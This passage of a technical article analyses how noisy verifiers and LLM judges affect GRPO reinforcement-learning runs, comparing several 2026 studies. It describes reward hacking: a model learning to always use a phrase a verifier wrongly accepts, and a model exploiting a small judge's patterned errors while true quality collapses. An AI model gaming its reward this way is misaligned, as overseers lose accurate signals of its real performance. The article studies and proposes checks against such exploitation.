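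The Qwen results fit this explanation, because the gain grows steadily as $J$ falls. The Llama results don't, since their largest gain is at $J=0.5$. In a further test with 50 steps per run, the correction still gained 5.6 to 6.7 points when there was no limit on how far a token's probability could move. This also counts against the penalty as the whole cause, because the penalty has little effect on a model that has barely moved from its starting point. With the tightest limit, the effect of the correction was between −1.2 and +1.1 points, which suggests that step size mattered.

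Chance probably accounts for some of the rest, because each setting had only one run. Three corrected Llama runs scored 2.8 to 5.4 points higher than the run with exact marks, although they had the same expected gradient and more noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. One unlucky run with exact marks would explain all three results equally well.

Their GRPO experiments give a rough estimate of this chance variation. In three comparisons, they corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which cancels the correction. The advantages were therefore the same as without it, yet accuracy changed by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points. These figures measure how much two equivalent runs differ, so the drop isn't evidence, as they claim, that the correction needs a different divisor. With the new divisor, the gains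 over ordinary GRPO were 2.2, 2.7 and 2.8 points, all smaller than the 3.7-point difference between equivalent runs.

The new divisor estimates the standard deviation that exact marks would have had. It is calculated by subtracting the variance due to flips from the variance of the corrected marks, then taking the square root. This changes the update, though perhaps not for the better. For groups of five, with a false-acceptance rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, a group with one accepted answer gets 2.2 times its ordinary GRPO weight, while groups with two, three or four get 1.3 to 1.4 times theirs. But five wrong answers produce one false acceptance on average, so the largest increase goes to the groups most likely to contain only wrong answers. With the rates estimated for one of the real reward models (2% and 39%), the estimated variance is negative for a group with four accepted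 answers, so an arbitrary floor sets its weight.

The correction is useful when error rates differ between kinds of prompt. If $J$ is 0.9 for algebra and 0.5 for geometry, the uncorrected run gives geometry too little weight, and dividing each reward by the $J$ for its kind of prompt restores the balance. This division also multiplies the variance of the geometry rewards by 4, compared with 1.2 for algebra. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts and left finer-grained rates to future work.

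No version of the correction handles errors that the model can learn to trigger. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer containing a certain reassuring phrase, and a fifth of wrong answers contain it at first, so the false-acceptance rate starts at 20%. Once the model always uses the phrase, every answer passes and $J$ is zero, but a correction based on the old rates still divides by 0.7.

### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

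Two papers seem to disagree about the long-run effect of random marking errors. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training with these errors settles at a strictly lower accuracy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) concludes that noise mainly slows learning as long as $J$ is above zero. In its idealised model of GRPO, the probability of wrong answers falls towards zero when $J$ is positive, stays constant when $J=0$ and rises towards 1 when $J$ is negative.

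The two theorems differ because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues include it in their proof, while Rad and colleagues leave it out of their main result. When Rad and colleagues add it, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal moves that point towards the starting model.

For a run that only subtracts the group mean and has penalty strength $\kappa$, the final odds of a wrong answer are the starting odds times $e^{-J/\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 0.25$, a model that starts at 40% accuracy ends at 97.3% with exact marks ($J=1$) and at 91.6% with $J=0.7$.

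With El Mansouri and colleagues' penalty strength of 0.01, this formula gives an accuracy very close to 100% for both runs. Rad and colleagues' equation gives the penalty more effect near perfect accuracy, but the gap between the runs is still only about one point if the penalty has the same strength relative to the learning rate. Neither formula explains why Qwen's accuracy was 4.9 points lower at $J=0.7$ than with exact marks. The penalty explains why the proofs disagree, but probably not why accuracy fell in the experiments.

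Limited training is a better candidate. When the program divides by the group's standard deviation, noise slows learning by the factor

$$J\times\frac{\text{standard deviation of exact marks}}{\text{standard deviation of noisy marks}}$$

With error rates of 20% and 10% and large groups, the model learns from a prompt at 70% of the normal speed when it solves the prompt half the time, at 56% when it solves it 90% of the time and at 23% when it solves it 99% of the time. Rad and colleagues derive that, in the long run, the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ with exact rewards but only as $1/t$ with false rejections, where $t$ is the number of steps. Cutting a small error tenfold therefore takes about 3 times as many steps with exact rewards and 10 times as many with false rejections, and this slower progress can easily be mistaken for a limit on what the model can learn.

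Rad and colleagues tested their theory on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to write Python programs. They flipped the results of unit tests at random, set the penalty to zero and averaged five runs of 1,410 steps. Accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| $J$ | False acceptances, false rejections | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0%, 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20%, 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
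| 0.3 | 0%, 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70%, 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50%, 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60%, 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The change of direction around $J=0$ is clear. The gains are roughly proportional to $J$, as expected from slower learning in runs of equal length, but a lower ceiling could produce the same figures. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end. Running the noisy settings several times longer would help distinguish slower learning from a lower ceiling.

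False acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the end of training, but the start of training explains it better. When only 13% of answers are right, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives much more varied rewards than one that rejects 70% of right answers, and GRPO divides by that variation. For groups of eight, the expected update is about 25% larger with false rejections than with false acceptances. The formulas for the end of training predict the opposite result, since the faster $1/t^2$ rate requires that there be no false rejections.

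### Random flips compared with real judges

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, examined how the pattern of errors matters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, with 16 responses per problem, GRPO and no drift penalty. In the main experiment, the program sometimes flipped every test result for every response in a group. Exact tests on 90 other problems gave these results, averaged over two late checkpoints and three to six runs per setting:

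| Groups flipped | Average test score | Difference from no flips, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Losses at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points, and Plesner and colleagues make no claim of a general threshold. (At 50% a little signal remained, because the program never flipped the penalty for leaving out the code.)

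Noise that flips every mark in a group together is mild. It reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else, so if it occurs with probability $p$, the expected advantages are $1-2p$ times the correct ones. A group in which all responses are equally good still contributes nothing. If marks were instead flipped independently at a rate of 10%, 81% of groups with 16 passing responses would contain at least one false failure, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would give those groups full weight.

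At a noise rate of 10%, the final score was lower when flips differed between responses than when the whole group shared them. It was 0.883 with whole-group flips and 0.881 when the program flipped one test for the whole group, but 0.863 when it flipped individual responses and 0.852 when it flipped individual test results. The last three figures come from two runs each. A second model, with mostly one run per pattern, also did worse when flips differed between responses.

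All these flips were drawn afresh at random each time a problem came up. Each problem came up about 33 times in 260 steps, so its errors largely averaged out, whereas an error in the answer key would have recurred all 33 times. Plesner and colleagues came closer to such repeated errors when they had language models predict the test results at temperature zero. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

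The small judge's error rate alone can't easily explain this collapse. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that are right with the share of true passes that it finds, was between 0.72 and 0.85. If 88% of tests really pass, randomly flipping 30% of the results would give an F1 score of 0.80, yet flipping whole groups at that rate lowered performance by only two points. The collapse more likely happened because the small judge's errors followed patterns that the model could learn. However, this was a single run, and each judge graded the answers of the model trained with it.

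### Checking the reward against quality

Plesner and colleagues detected the collapse because they could compare the judge with exact tests. A run that uses a judge or reward model needs a similar check, such as expert ratings, an exact verifier on a subset of tasks, or a judge from another model family that shares neither the training reward nor its preference data.

The training judge and the independent judge should score the same responses. Plesner and colleagues compared the training judge's scores on training problems with test results on other problems, so some of the gap could have come from the model memorising its training set. A better routine is to set aside 200 prompts, have the model answer them every 50 steps or so, and send each answer to both judges.

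Using the same prompts each time makes the comparison more precise, for the same reason that a prompt baseline reduces variance. If the independent judge is as noisy as the one in the running example, the change between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 0.10 points with the same prompts, compared with 0.22 with fresh prompts each time.

Training can continue while both the judge's reward and independently measured quality rise, even if the reward rises faster. If the reward rises while independent quality stays flat, the model is mostly learning the judge's errors. A reasonable rule is to stop when independent quality has been at least two standard errors below its best value at two consecutive evaluations, then return to the best checkpoint. This requires saving checkpoints throughout the run, because a peak can be identified only after it has passed.

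The highest score among many checkpoints is also partly due to luck. In this example, the highest score among 20 equally good checkpoints would be about 0.13 points too high, so the chosen checkpoint needs to be scored again on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In Plesner and colleagues' runs without flips, the best score averaged 0.900 and the final score averaged 0.884. Some of that difference probably comes from selecting the highest score.

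A verifier's two error rates are also worth remeasuring on current answers. Checking its marks on 100 right and 100 wrong answers estimates $J$ with a standard error of about 0.05. A false-acceptance rate that climbs during training is an early sign that the model has found a way to exploit the verifier, and it can appear while accuracy is still rising. If $J$ is near zero, more training won't help until someone repairs the verifier.

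Lowering variance calls for more frequent evaluations, because the model may now change more in the same 50 steps. Spacing the evaluations by KL divergence from the starting model avoids having to guess how much more.
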